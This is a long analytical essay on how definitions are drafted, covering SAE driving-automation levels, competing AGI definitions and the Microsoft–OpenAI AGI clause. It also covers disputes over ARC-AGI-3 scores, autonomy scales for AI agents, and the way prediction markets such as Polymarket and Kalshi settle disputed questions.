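People in the survey did best at the two ends of the scale, where either the person or the car does nearly everything. Seppelt and colleagues therefore proposed telling consumers only whether they are "driving" or "riding". The survey didn't test these words as a replacement for the levels, but they would be harder to misuse than a number. A "driving" label next to the name "Full Self-Driving" would clearly contradict it, and a seller couldn't expect "driving++" to convince buyers that they could stop watching.

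The pair works least well for Level 3, whose user is riding until an alert and may then have to drive. Seppelt and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving Level 3 out of their six categories. SAE's new label addresses it by mentioning the alert, which makes the label much longer. For a car with a Level 3 feature, the extra length is probably justified, because someone who believes they are simply riding may be asleep when the alert comes.

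A regulator can instead restrict the names. An early draft of California's regulations, described in Teslarati's *CA DMV takes aim at Tesla and makers of 'auto-pilot'*, would have restricted the terms "self-driving", "automated" and "auto-pilot", along with any other statement that would lead a reasonable person to believe a vehicle was autonomous. A list of terms is easy to enforce, but a seller can evade it by inventing another word. The general test covers new words, but arguments over what a reasonable person would believe can take years.

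Such a rule is fairer to sellers if the forbidden word has a settled meaning. SAE considers "self-driving" too inconsistent to use, but Smith (2025), in *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving*, argues that developers, including Tesla, and regulators broadly agree that the term applies only to a system whose user doesn't need to pay attention. The two positions are partly compatible. "Self-driving" could describe both Level 3 and Level 4 features, so engineers can't use it to tell them apart, but a regulator who only wants to keep the word off Level 2 features doesn't need that precision.

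Labels and naming rules don't show whether a system drives well. China has separate performance requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, which is better than the approach in the DMV's memo, where the level was supposed to depend on a mileage figure.

Lawmakers must also choose whether to cite a specific edition of J3016, as California did with an old one, or whichever edition is current. If a law cites a specific edition, companies know what they must comply with, and SAE, a private association whose members include carmakers' engineers, can't change the law by revising its document. But the law then excludes later corrections, and California's excluded the sentence that dealt most directly with supervised prototypes. If a law cites the current edition, corrections take effect automatically, but so does any change that legislators would have rejected.

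### Lessons for drafters

Writers should give names, not numbers, to categories that aren't meant to be ranked. If they also want to record how well systems perform, they need a separate measure with its own units, so that sellers can advertise improvements honestly. Much of the demand for "Level 2+" came from makers who had a better product but no agreed way to say so.

The Tesla classification dispute shows how a rule should handle companies that classify their own products. A company may be the only party that knows what it is building, so a regulator sometimes has to ask. But the rule should specify which statements count as evidence and require the company to make the same statement in its filings and its advertisements. It also has to define when an updated product becomes a new one. AI developers often improve a model while keeping its name, so a threshold that applies to "the model"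 invites the same argument as City Streets did.

Sellers will use whatever words the definition doesn't restrict, so a drafter who cares about public understanding has to cover product names as well as official categories. The test should compare the name with what the product can do when it is advertised, as the DMV did, not with what the company hopes it will do. The test works much faster if the seller needs approval before using the name.

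Finally, a rule that uses someone else's definition should cite the edition by date and require a named body to review each new edition within a fixed time. With such a rule, California could have considered SAE's sentence about test drivers when SAE published it, and adopted or rejected it before Tesla's customers were on the road.

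## Definitions of AGI and of AI autonomy levels

People who disagree about what "Level 3" driving automation means can look it up in SAE's document, but no standards body maintains a definition of AGI. Anyone who uses the term in a contract, forecast or press briefing therefore has to choose among several definitions or write a new one.

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a little-noticed 1997 paper. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed it again in the early 2000s as a book title, according to 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026). By then people were calling chess programs and spam filters "artificial intelligence", and the book's contributors wanted a name for the field's original ambition, a machine with the whole of human intelligence. Because the term named an ambition, it didn't need a cut-off for what counted as AGI, and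 it didn't get one until companies and researchers began to claim that they were close.

### What the main definitions fix

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable ...". This definition requires autonomy, breadth and better-than-human results, but not consciousness or a particular way of thinking. It doesn't specify which humans the systems must outperform or how to add up work, so "most" could refer to kinds of job, hours worked or wages paid. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, pointed out in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that economic value depends on labour markets, regulation and what societies choose to reward. If an AI system did a trade's work for almost nothing, the market value of that work would fall, which could reduce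 the share of economically valuable work at which the system outperforms people.

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) replaces the single threshold with a grid of generality and performance. The performance levels are "emerging", "competent", "expert", "virtuoso" and "superhuman". A competent AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and an expert AGI reaches the 90th percentile. The word "skilled" makes this much more demanding than it sounds because, as Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?*, employers fill most jobs with people who have specialised in them, not people picked at random. According to Todd, DeepMind's 2025 update still rated AI as emerging but not competent.

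The grid doesn't specify the tasks. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) describes a second DeepMind framework, published in March 2026, that partly does. It divides general intelligence into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive function, problem solving and social cognition. Evaluators give a system unpublished tests and compare its results with those of a representative sample of people. Good tests didn't yet exist for all ten faculties, so DeepMind and Kaggle, a site that runs data-science competitions, offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests in the five areas where they were weakest. The evaluation produces a profile of strengths and weaknesses, and someone must still judge whether that profile counts as AGI.

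Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed in 2023 that AGI had already arrived because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that generality and skill are independent, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He thinks language is special because a system that has mastered it can attempt an open-ended set of tasks. People who lose their language to brain damage may still do mathematics or play chess, but he argues that language models don't separate language from reasoning in this way.

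The claim is less radical than it sounds, because DeepMind also says that emerging AGI exists. The disagreement is mostly over whether the lowest level should be called AGI without a qualifier. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition is hard to use as a milestone because it sets no minimum for how well the system must perform the tasks it attempts. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests, is stricter and requires a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This is close to what Joscha Bach wants, and it would exclude a model that needs far more examples than a person to learn the same thing.

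### A definition with a score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues went furthest in quantifying AGI. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), they define it as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They took their list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built by studying which test scores correlate. Each of ten domains is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

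| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that satisfies several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
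| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone you met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Pick the larger of two numbers quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The paper specifies tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so evaluators can use the best tests available at the time, and a developer can't score 100 by training on one dataset. But grading then requires judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people may produce different scores and leave readers to decide which grader is reasonable. This is tolerable in research but would be awkward in a contract. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates the definition highly for its comparison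 group, but finds it unclear on whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when a person prompts it.

The total is also easy to misread. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% with nothing for long-term memory storage and be "functionally impaired by a form of 'amnesia'". A system with 90% in every domain would get the same total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) traces the problem to the arithmetic mean and offers an alternative that takes account of how well the abilities hang together. The geometric mean shows how much the method matters. For ten domain scores it is

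(*x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*₁₀)^(1/10)

which gives the evenly skilled system 90% and the amnesiac one 0%. GPT-5 would also get 0%. The choice of mean doesn't affect the milestone itself, because either method gives 100% only to a system with full marks everywhere. It matters a great deal to someone who sees 57% and concludes that AI is more than halfway there.

Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. In August 2026, their website for the definition still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so its headline number was for a model that several newer generations had overtaken.

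| Definition | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Autonomy, better than humans, most valuable work | Which humans, how to count work, who decides |
| DeepMind's levels | Percentile among skilled adults, non-physical tasks | Which tasks, and how many |
| DeepMind's faculties | Ten areas, unpublished tests, a human sample | What profile would count as AGI |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Ability to do untrained tasks through language | How well |
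| ARC Prize | Learning any human skill as efficiently as a person | A test that covers every skill |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten domains, weights, 100% mark | Who grades, and how much prompting is allowed |

### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause

For several years, a good deal of money depended on the meaning of AGI, because under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through OpenAI's public statements.

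When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". The only public definition of AGI was in OpenAI's charter, and OpenAI later said that its own board would decide when AGI had arrived. This favoured OpenAI, which would regain control of its technology by declaring AGI. The vague definition also had a legitimate purpose, because it let the board withhold a dangerously capable system from commercial use without first proving its case to an investor.

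In December 2024 *The Information* reported a much narrower test from an undisclosed 2023 agreement. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, about $100 billion in all. This test favoured Microsoft, because OpenAI couldn't withdraw its technology until it had systems that could generate those profits. It is a poor definition of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has generated billions without being generally intelligent, and a highly capable system with equally capable competitors might earn very little. The test was also imprecise despite its dollar figure. It reportedly required only that the systems be able to generate the profits, so the companies could have ended up in court over whether a profit forecast was sound.

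In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until the panel verified AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or after 2030, whichever came first. The deal protected Microsoft from a declaration made by OpenAI alone, and it gave OpenAI an end date for the research rights even if the panel never verified AGI. But The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* noted that the companies had not published a definition of AGI, the panel's criteria or its members' names.

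Neither company's chief executive seemed to believe in the term. In 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman called AGI "not a super useful term", and Microsoft's Satya Nadella said that claiming an AGI milestone for oneself was "nonsensical benchmark hacking". In March of that year OpenAI wrote that the first AGI would be "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". That view may well be right, but it fits poorly with a contract in which valuable rights expire on a single day.

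On 27 February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged. This suited both companies because they could assure investors that the deal was still in force without revealing what would end it.

Two months later, Microsoft and OpenAI dropped the milestone. Under the terms of 27 April, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", while Microsoft stops paying a share to OpenAI. Willison reads those five words as the end of the clause. No declaration can now cut short Microsoft's licence or the payments it receives. OpenAI can license its technology to others and has a limit on what it owes, and it didn't have to convince a panel of anything to get these terms. The licence now runs to a fixed date,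 so nobody needs experts to verify when it ends.

### The claims of September 2026

At the end of a press briefing on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". When one of them asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied, according to 虎嗅网, that AGI was no longer tied to the agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a mission-level, spiritual concept. Six months earlier, a declaration by OpenAI would have gone to the expert panel. By September, a declaration had no contractual effect, so OpenAI could benefit from the term's prestige without anyone being entitled to check the claim.

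Brockman thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and that people might later date AGI to about that time and perhaps to GPT-6 Astra. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, interprets this as a historical claim, not a report that Astra had passed a measurement. The first smartphone began the smartphone era without having every feature of today's phones. That interpretation is fair, but it means that no test result available in September could have shown Brockman to be wrong. He went further in an interview quoted in AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), saying "For me personally, I do think we're there."

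Three days after the briefing, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". TechSpot counted this as his second such declaration of the year and thought he sounded as if he was selling chips. He did have a financial interest. In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI built data centres full of Nvidia's processors, and Huang's post about Astra also mentioned the Nvidia systems that had trained it. The larger problem was that he gave no definition, since a claim can be true even if the person making it stands to gain. According to 吴, he had offered a definition in 2024, when he said that within five years AI might pass almost every exam people set. If Huang had used that definition again, readers could have checked Astra's exam results.

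The psychologist Gary Marcus called Huang's post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, told Information Age he was very confident that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. If Walsh is right, Astra falls short of Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which requires full marks in every domain. It might still satisfy OpenAI's charter, because few employers pay for such tasks. Johnson's objection applies under any definition. She said there was no stable definition or measurement for judging the claim, so Astra's high scores showed only that it was good at what those tests measure.

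The consultancy Forrester had at least written its criteria down beforehand. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* applies a definition from August 2025: software that autonomously pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. It judges Astra to have reached the first of four stages. But it describes that stage as effective work "within a specific domain under close supervision", which is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires autonomy across domains. It also says that the stage arrived a year earlier than anyone thought possible, although Forrester itself had forecast it for 2026 to 2030. Writing criteria in advance lets readers check a claim against them, as it does here, but doesn't guarantee that the criteria are consistent.

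The AGI Society, which runs the field's research conference, took a more useful approach and judged Astra against tests that researchers had already proposed. Some are very different from the usual benchmarks. In Steve Wozniak's coffee test, for example, a machine must walk into an unfamiliar home and make coffee, and in Nils Nilsson's employment test it must do the jobs that people are paid for. The AGI Society found that no test was generally accepted and that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several of the proposed dimensions. For the Turing test and the Lovelace test, which checks whether a machine can originate something its designers can't explain, it had to cite evidence from earlier GPT models.

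Its report also shows how easily one system can be credited with another's work. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra had only formalised and verified it. A company's systems might together meet every part of a definition without any one of them meeting the whole definition. Astra's own test results were uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which 吴 describes as closer to real office work.

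### Why Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Brockman's favourite evidence was ARC-AGI-3, on which Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. OpenAI had explained the cause of such gaps five weeks before the launch, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8%. The standard harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol could see its past moves and a few brief notes, but not the plans behind them, and had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the oldest messages instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

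Astra's results suggest that memory affected its scores far more than reasoning effort did. ARC Prize ran it at six levels of reasoning effort. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness, but stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features, even with reasoning switched off. OpenAI quoted the best of the six results, but this overstated Astra's performance very little. In the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little, perhaps because the harness had less reasoning to discard.

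ARC Prize considers both tests legitimate. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and ARC Prize expects a future AGI to solve the games with it. The second harness measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. The second seems fairer for judging what a customer can get Astra to do, since a person playing these games isn't made to forget their plan after every move. By the checks for honest revision, the dispute was handled well, partly because OpenAI made its argument before Astra's result, although after Sol's embarrassing one, and because ARC Prize will keep publishing both scores.

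According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The proper comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. TNW also reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level in a harness built by Nvidia. If a perfect score meant AGI, Opus 5 in that harness would qualify too. OpenAI also changed five figures in its announcement after publishing it, and one of Astra's error rates went from 4.2% to 2% and back. A contract that relied on "the developer's published score" could therefore have had different outcomes at different times that day.

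In the harness with memory, Astra also needed fewer moves than people on 96% of levels, using 52% fewer on average. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of moves among those who finished each level, so the comparison leaves out people who gave up, as METR's task times do. This makes Astra's result more impressive, because the people who finished were presumably the better players.

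ARC Prize said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it kept to that position. The games have fixed rules and definite goals and always respond to a move in the same way, whereas the real world is open-ended. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Hendrycks and colleagues would have a further reservation, because they regard large amounts of stored context as a workaround for missing long-term memory, not a substitute for it. Huxiu (虎嗅网) notes that Astra invented a compact notation for each game and lost it when the game ended.

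### Autonomy levels for AI agents

Researchers have also written autonomy scales for AI agents, systems that take actions as well as answer questions. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales to SAE's levels and to a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised for remotely controlling undersea vehicles.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Much like SAE's driving levels, this definition depends on how the system was designed. The paper illustrates its five levels with one agent asked to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy. At Level 1, the user is an operator who plans the research while the agent suggests searches and summarises reports. At Level 2, the user and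 agent collaborate by dividing the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time. At Level 3, the agent leads and consults the user about which literature to explore. At Level 4, the agent asks the user only when it is stuck or needs approval, for example to log in to a database. At Level 5, the user can watch the activity log and press an emergency stop, but can't otherwise intervene.

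They separate autonomy from capability. A very capable agent is at a low level if it has to consult its user before each action, and a program that only does arithmetic may be highly autonomous if it runs all day unsupervised. This is an advantage over ladders that mix the two. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes one that begins with "a single automated task", moves to a range of tasks, and ends with all tasks performed without oversight. An agent that does one narrow job for a year without oversight has no clear place on that ladder. SAE's driving automation levels have a similar problem, because Level 5 differs from Level 4 only in where the feature works.

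The same level number can also mean different things on different scales. *Levels of AGI* has its own autonomy scale, which names levels after the AI's role, while Feng and colleagues name them after the user's. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses a scheme called TGP, which grades agents by what they are allowed to do.

| Level | Feng and colleagues: the user is | DeepMind: the AI is | TGP: the agent may |
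|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Tool | Analyse and recommend |
| 2 | Collaborator | Consultant | Act after a person approves |
| 3 | Consultant | Collaborator | Act alone within set limits |
| 4 | Approver | Expert | Also delegate to other agents |
| 5 | Observer | Agent | No such level |

An agent that works alone but needs a person's approval for anything consequential is at Level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale and Level 2 on TGP's. TGP's documentation states that its levels apply only to TGP, but a customer who reads "Level 4 agent" in an advertisement won't know which scale the seller used.

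Feng and colleagues do more than SAE to stop developers from assigning their own levels. They propose that a third party, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it stays at or below that level, and the certifier would run private tests. If the developer changed the agent's tools, model or operating environment, it would have to renew the certificate. A similar rule would have forced a decision on when an updated Tesla product becomes a new one. Without a certifier, developers can again choose their own levels. The TrustX framework uses the same levels to help organisations sort the agents they build by risk, and requires stricter controls at higher levels. A team that wants fewer controls therefore has a reason to describe its agent as Level 3, just as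 Tesla had a reason to describe its software as Level 2.

Testing an agent's autonomy level is harder than certifying it. Feng and colleagues suggest that an evaluator set a pass mark and first run the agent with no help. If it passes, it is Level 5. Otherwise, a user gives it increasing help until it passes, and the amount of help determines its level. This test measures how much help an agent needs, but their definition concerns how much its design lets it do alone. An agent that accepts no instructions once it has started and fails half its tasks would be Level 5 by the definition, yet it would fail the unassisted round, and the evaluator would start testing for a lower level. A regulator should probably worry about this agent more than about a competent one. SAE avoided the conflict by declaring that no set of tests could establish a level, which left outsiders with little to rely on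 except the manufacturer's own claim.

A certified level can also overstate how closely people supervise an agent. Feng and colleagues ask how to stop users from approving actions without looking, without claiming to have an answer. In their example, a Level 4 agent that can earn money by itself once a user clicks "approve" poses much the same risks as a Level 5 agent that needs no click.

Feng and colleagues write that "more autonomy does not simply mean a better agent". They recommend Level 1 for high-stakes expert work and think the risks of Level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. SAE gave similar warnings, but sellers still treated its numbers as grades. They will probably do the same with these levels, especially since DeepMind's scale presents greater autonomy as something that more capable systems make possible. The role names are better than the numbers because a description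 like "You approve its actions" gives a buyer the essential information and wouldn't be mistaken for a score.

### Whether to drop the term

Some critics think no definition can make "AGI" a useful term. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) call it a vague label whose definitions mostly suit the people trying to build it. They argue that it inspires awe, as "AI" did before marketers overused it, and so helps companies get public money and avoid regulation. It also lets politicians who expect AGI to solve homelessness or climate change put off acting on these problems. Hanna and Bender advise readers to ask which social problems a person promising AGI wants to hide. Altman has since come close to agreeing about the term, calling it an "irrelevant marketing term" shortly before Astra's launch.

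Part of Hanna and Bender's case is outdated. They described chatbots as proficient only at predicting words. That description is hard to apply to a system that works out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people do. But their political argument doesn't depend on the systems being weak, because governments can waste money on the promise of a powerful technology just as easily.

The best reply is that people can use a vague term to decide what to think about, even if they can't use it to decide who owes what. Legg and his colleagues used the name AGI to find each other without agreeing on a cut-off. Bauschard, who writes about education, argues that AI can make the assumptions behind schooling obsolete without satisfying every philosopher's definition of AGI, so teachers shouldn't wait for one. Forrester suggests that managers ask what they would do differently if a more independent system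 appeared next year, which is a sensible question whatever they call the system. None of these people needs someone to rule on whether AGI has been achieved, but OpenAI and Microsoft did, and they replaced the term with dates.

Another option is to replace the term "AGI". Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers "powerful AI", meaning a system that matches top experts in most important fields, works alone for hours, days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. Hendrycks and colleagues name several narrower milestones that could arrive before or after AGI, such as "Recursive AI", which could carry out all of AI research without human help. These terms focus on particular consequences, so people can plan for one without settling the rest. But a narrower term can still be vague. In 2025 Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March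 2028 and would "define what that means" when the time came.

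## How forecasting platforms settle disputed questions

A forecasting platform has to define its terms before a question opens, because people stake money or reputation on the answer from the first day. It publishes resolution criteria, the written rules for settling the question, and makes someone responsible for applying them. Most questions settle without dispute. The disputed ones are useful to anyone writing AI milestones because they show that traders have disagreed even about clothing, phone calls and the sale of some bitcoin, which are all much easier to define than machine intelligence.

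### Who decides

On Metaculus, people forecast to build a track record and sometimes to win prizes, and the staff settle every question. According to Metaculus' *Question writing*, question writers have no authority over their own questions, and staff normally reject any question that would take them more than about 15 minutes to settle. If neither "yes" nor "no" fits, the staff can resolve a question as Ambiguous, usually because the facts are unclear, or annul it, usually because the question was flawed. Neither result counts towards anyone's score. This is fair to the forecasters, but their track records then cover only questions that had a clear answer.

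Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question, and suggests forecasting the country's score in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050 instead. Staff could look up that score quickly. But a country can become much less free without collapsing, so the new question is easier to settle partly because it is about a different outcome.

Manifold uses play money, and the person who writes a question normally settles it. An author who decides that a question no longer works can cancel it, which returns everyone's stake, or settle it at a percentage. In the Manifold discussion *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, one user treats a trader's demand for cancellation as a sign that the author shouldn't cancel, since losing traders would like their stakes back however clear the question was. Another user says that a trader who notices an ambiguity may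 do better to bet without asking the author about it, because everyone sees the answer and somebody else may trade on it first. This discourages traders from asking questions that would prevent later disputes.

Kalshi is a real-money American exchange supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). It settles its own markets under rules it files with the CFTC. In *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026), a spokesperson says Kalshi avoids disputes by writing contracts with provisions "for all possible event scenarios".

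### Polymarket's procedure

Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival, leaves disputes on its international platform to outsiders. Traders there buy shares that pay $1 if they turn out to be right, so a price of 12 cents means that traders put the chance at about 12%. Most questions settle through UMA, a separate protocol that runs what it calls an optimistic oracle. An oracle supplies facts about the world to a program that can't look them up, and this one is optimistic because it accepts a claim unless somebody objects. Polymarket describes the steps:

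1. Once the outcome seems clear, anyone can propose it by posting a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can dispute the proposal by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the market settles, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
3. A first dispute leads to a new proposal and another two-hour window.
4. A second dispute sends the question to the holders of UMA's token, who debate it for 24 to 48 hours on the chat service Discord.
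5. The token holders vote for about two days, with one vote per token. They submit their votes in a concealed form and reveal them afterwards. Voters on the losing side forfeit part of their stake to the winning side.

A disputed market takes four to six days to settle, and trading continues in the meantime.

The two-hour window works only if someone who knows the answer is watching. Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process* illustrates this with a market on an Astros–Dodgers baseball game that settled wrongly.

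The bond deters frivolous disputes when little is at stake, but it does almost nothing when a trader has a lot to lose. Suppose a trader will receive $200,000 if a dispute succeeds and lose the $750 bond if it fails. With a probability *p* of success, the dispute is worth making if

200,000*p* > 750(1 − *p*)

which is true for any *p* above about 0.4%. A trader who privately thinks the proposal is correct may still dispute it.

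The vote has a different safeguard. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) explains that UMA is meant to make buying enough tokens to control a vote cost more than anyone could gain from it. In May 2026 all UMA tokens together were worth about $46 million, so half of them would have cost $23 million at that price. A month later, trading on a single Polymarket question had reached $345 million. Comparing these figures exaggerates the danger, because trading volume counts a share each time it changes hands and a large buyer would push up the token's price. But a buyer would need fewer than half the tokens if many holders don't vote.

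The penalty for losing also gives voters a reason to predict the majority instead of judging the question. A voter who is sure the answer is No, but expects most votes to go to Yes, protects their stake by voting Yes. This does little harm when the evidence is clear, because voters expect each other to vote for the truth. It does more harm when the evidence is mixed, and those questions are the most likely to reach a vote.

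### Four disputes

In 2025, traders put more than $200 million through a Polymarket question on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes what followed. Zelensky went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others objected that it lacked a tie or that the pieces didn't match. The BBC and the *New York Post* had called it a suit, according to *‘This Isn’t Decentralized,’ Says Polymarket Power User as Zelenskyy’s Suit Controversy Unfolds*. Traders proposed and disputed both answers before UMA's voters chose No. The losers complained that the judgement was subjective and that power was concentrated, and UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, denied that anyone had manipulated the vote.

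Kalshi faced a dispute over a clause in its market on whether Ali Khamenei would be out as Iran's Supreme Leader before 1 March 2026. When reports of his killing came out on 28 February, people holding Yes expected $1 a share. Kalshi instead invoked the clause, a "death carve-out", and settled the market at the last price before the news, as Finance Magnates' *‘Khamenei Out’ Market Becomes Legal Headache for Kalshi* reports. If that price had been 40 cents, for example, someone who had paid 20 cents for Yes would have doubled their money instead of quintupling it, and someone holding No would have received 60 cents instead of nothing.

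The clause was understandable because an exchange that pays out on a leader's death gives people a financial reason to kill him. Federal rules at the time also prohibited contracts on assassination, according to Sieroty's *Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot* (2026). But many traders had evidently bet based on the market's title without understanding the exception. Kalshi's chief executive apologised to users, DL News reports. Traders then filed a class action over the $54 million market, according to Fox Business' *Prediction market Kalshi sued over $54M Iranian leader bets after ‘death carveout’* (2026).

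Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May 2026 and disclosed the sale on 1 June. Everyone agreed on these facts. Polymarket had a market, with more than $60 million in trading, on whether the company would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026) describes both readings of the question. Traders holding Yes argued that the date of the sale counted. Polymarket told voters in a bulletin that nobody had confirmed a sale within the market's timeframe, and that later confirmation "does not qualify".

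While the question awaited the vote, Yes shares traded at 12 cents. Since the sale was no longer in doubt, that price reflected only how likely traders thought it was that the voters would count it. One trader lost $500,000 after the clarification, according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*. The same question with a 30 June deadline settled as Yes without a dispute.

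The fourth case was a Polymarket question on whether President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, would talk in March. Traders had put about $12 million into it. Two weeks into the war with Iran, reporters asked Trump whether he had spoken to Xi about it, and he replied, "I have." He gave no date, and Chinese state media, which often report such calls, never confirmed one. As Devor recounts, the price of Yes rose to 96.5 cents on 29 March without fresh news, apparently because a voter with roughly a tenth of the votes had announced a Yes vote on Discord. Concealed voting doesn't prevent this, because voters can still say in advance how they'll vote. Polymarket then declared that there was no "consensus of credible reporting" that the leaders had spoken. Dozens of voters switched, and the market settled as No.

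### Kinds of dispute

| Kind of dispute | Example | What people disagreed about |
|---|---|---|
| An undefined everyday word | Zelensky's suit | Whether it needed a tie and matching cloth |
| Letter against spirit | Khamenei | Whether a death counted as leaving office |
| A source that fails or contradicts another | Trump and Xi | Whether the president's word was enough |
| An event at the edge of the deadline | Strategy's bitcoin | The date of the sale or of its disclosure |
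| A clarification after trading began | Strategy; Trump and Xi | Whether it explained the rules or changed them |
| A resolver with an interest in the answer | Trump and Xi | Whether voters were judging or protecting their bets |
| A result the question has no room for | The 2024 World Blitz chess title | Which of two joint champions had won |

*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) gives the example of a chess title shared by Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi. Polymarket's format allowed only one outcome to be true, so traders may all have understood "winner" in the same way and still had no correct answer to choose.

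A word can also have a clear meaning that nobody can check. The question that drew $345 million, on peace between the US and Iran, required a "permanent" end to hostilities. Dina (2026) reports in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that the two countries announced an interim agreement in June 2026 to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, and that traders disagreed about whether it qualified. If "permanent" describes the terms of the agreement, anyone with the text can check it, but if it describes how long the peace lasts, no one can answer Yes by any deadline. A milestone such as "AI has permanently overtaken human programmers" would have the same defect.

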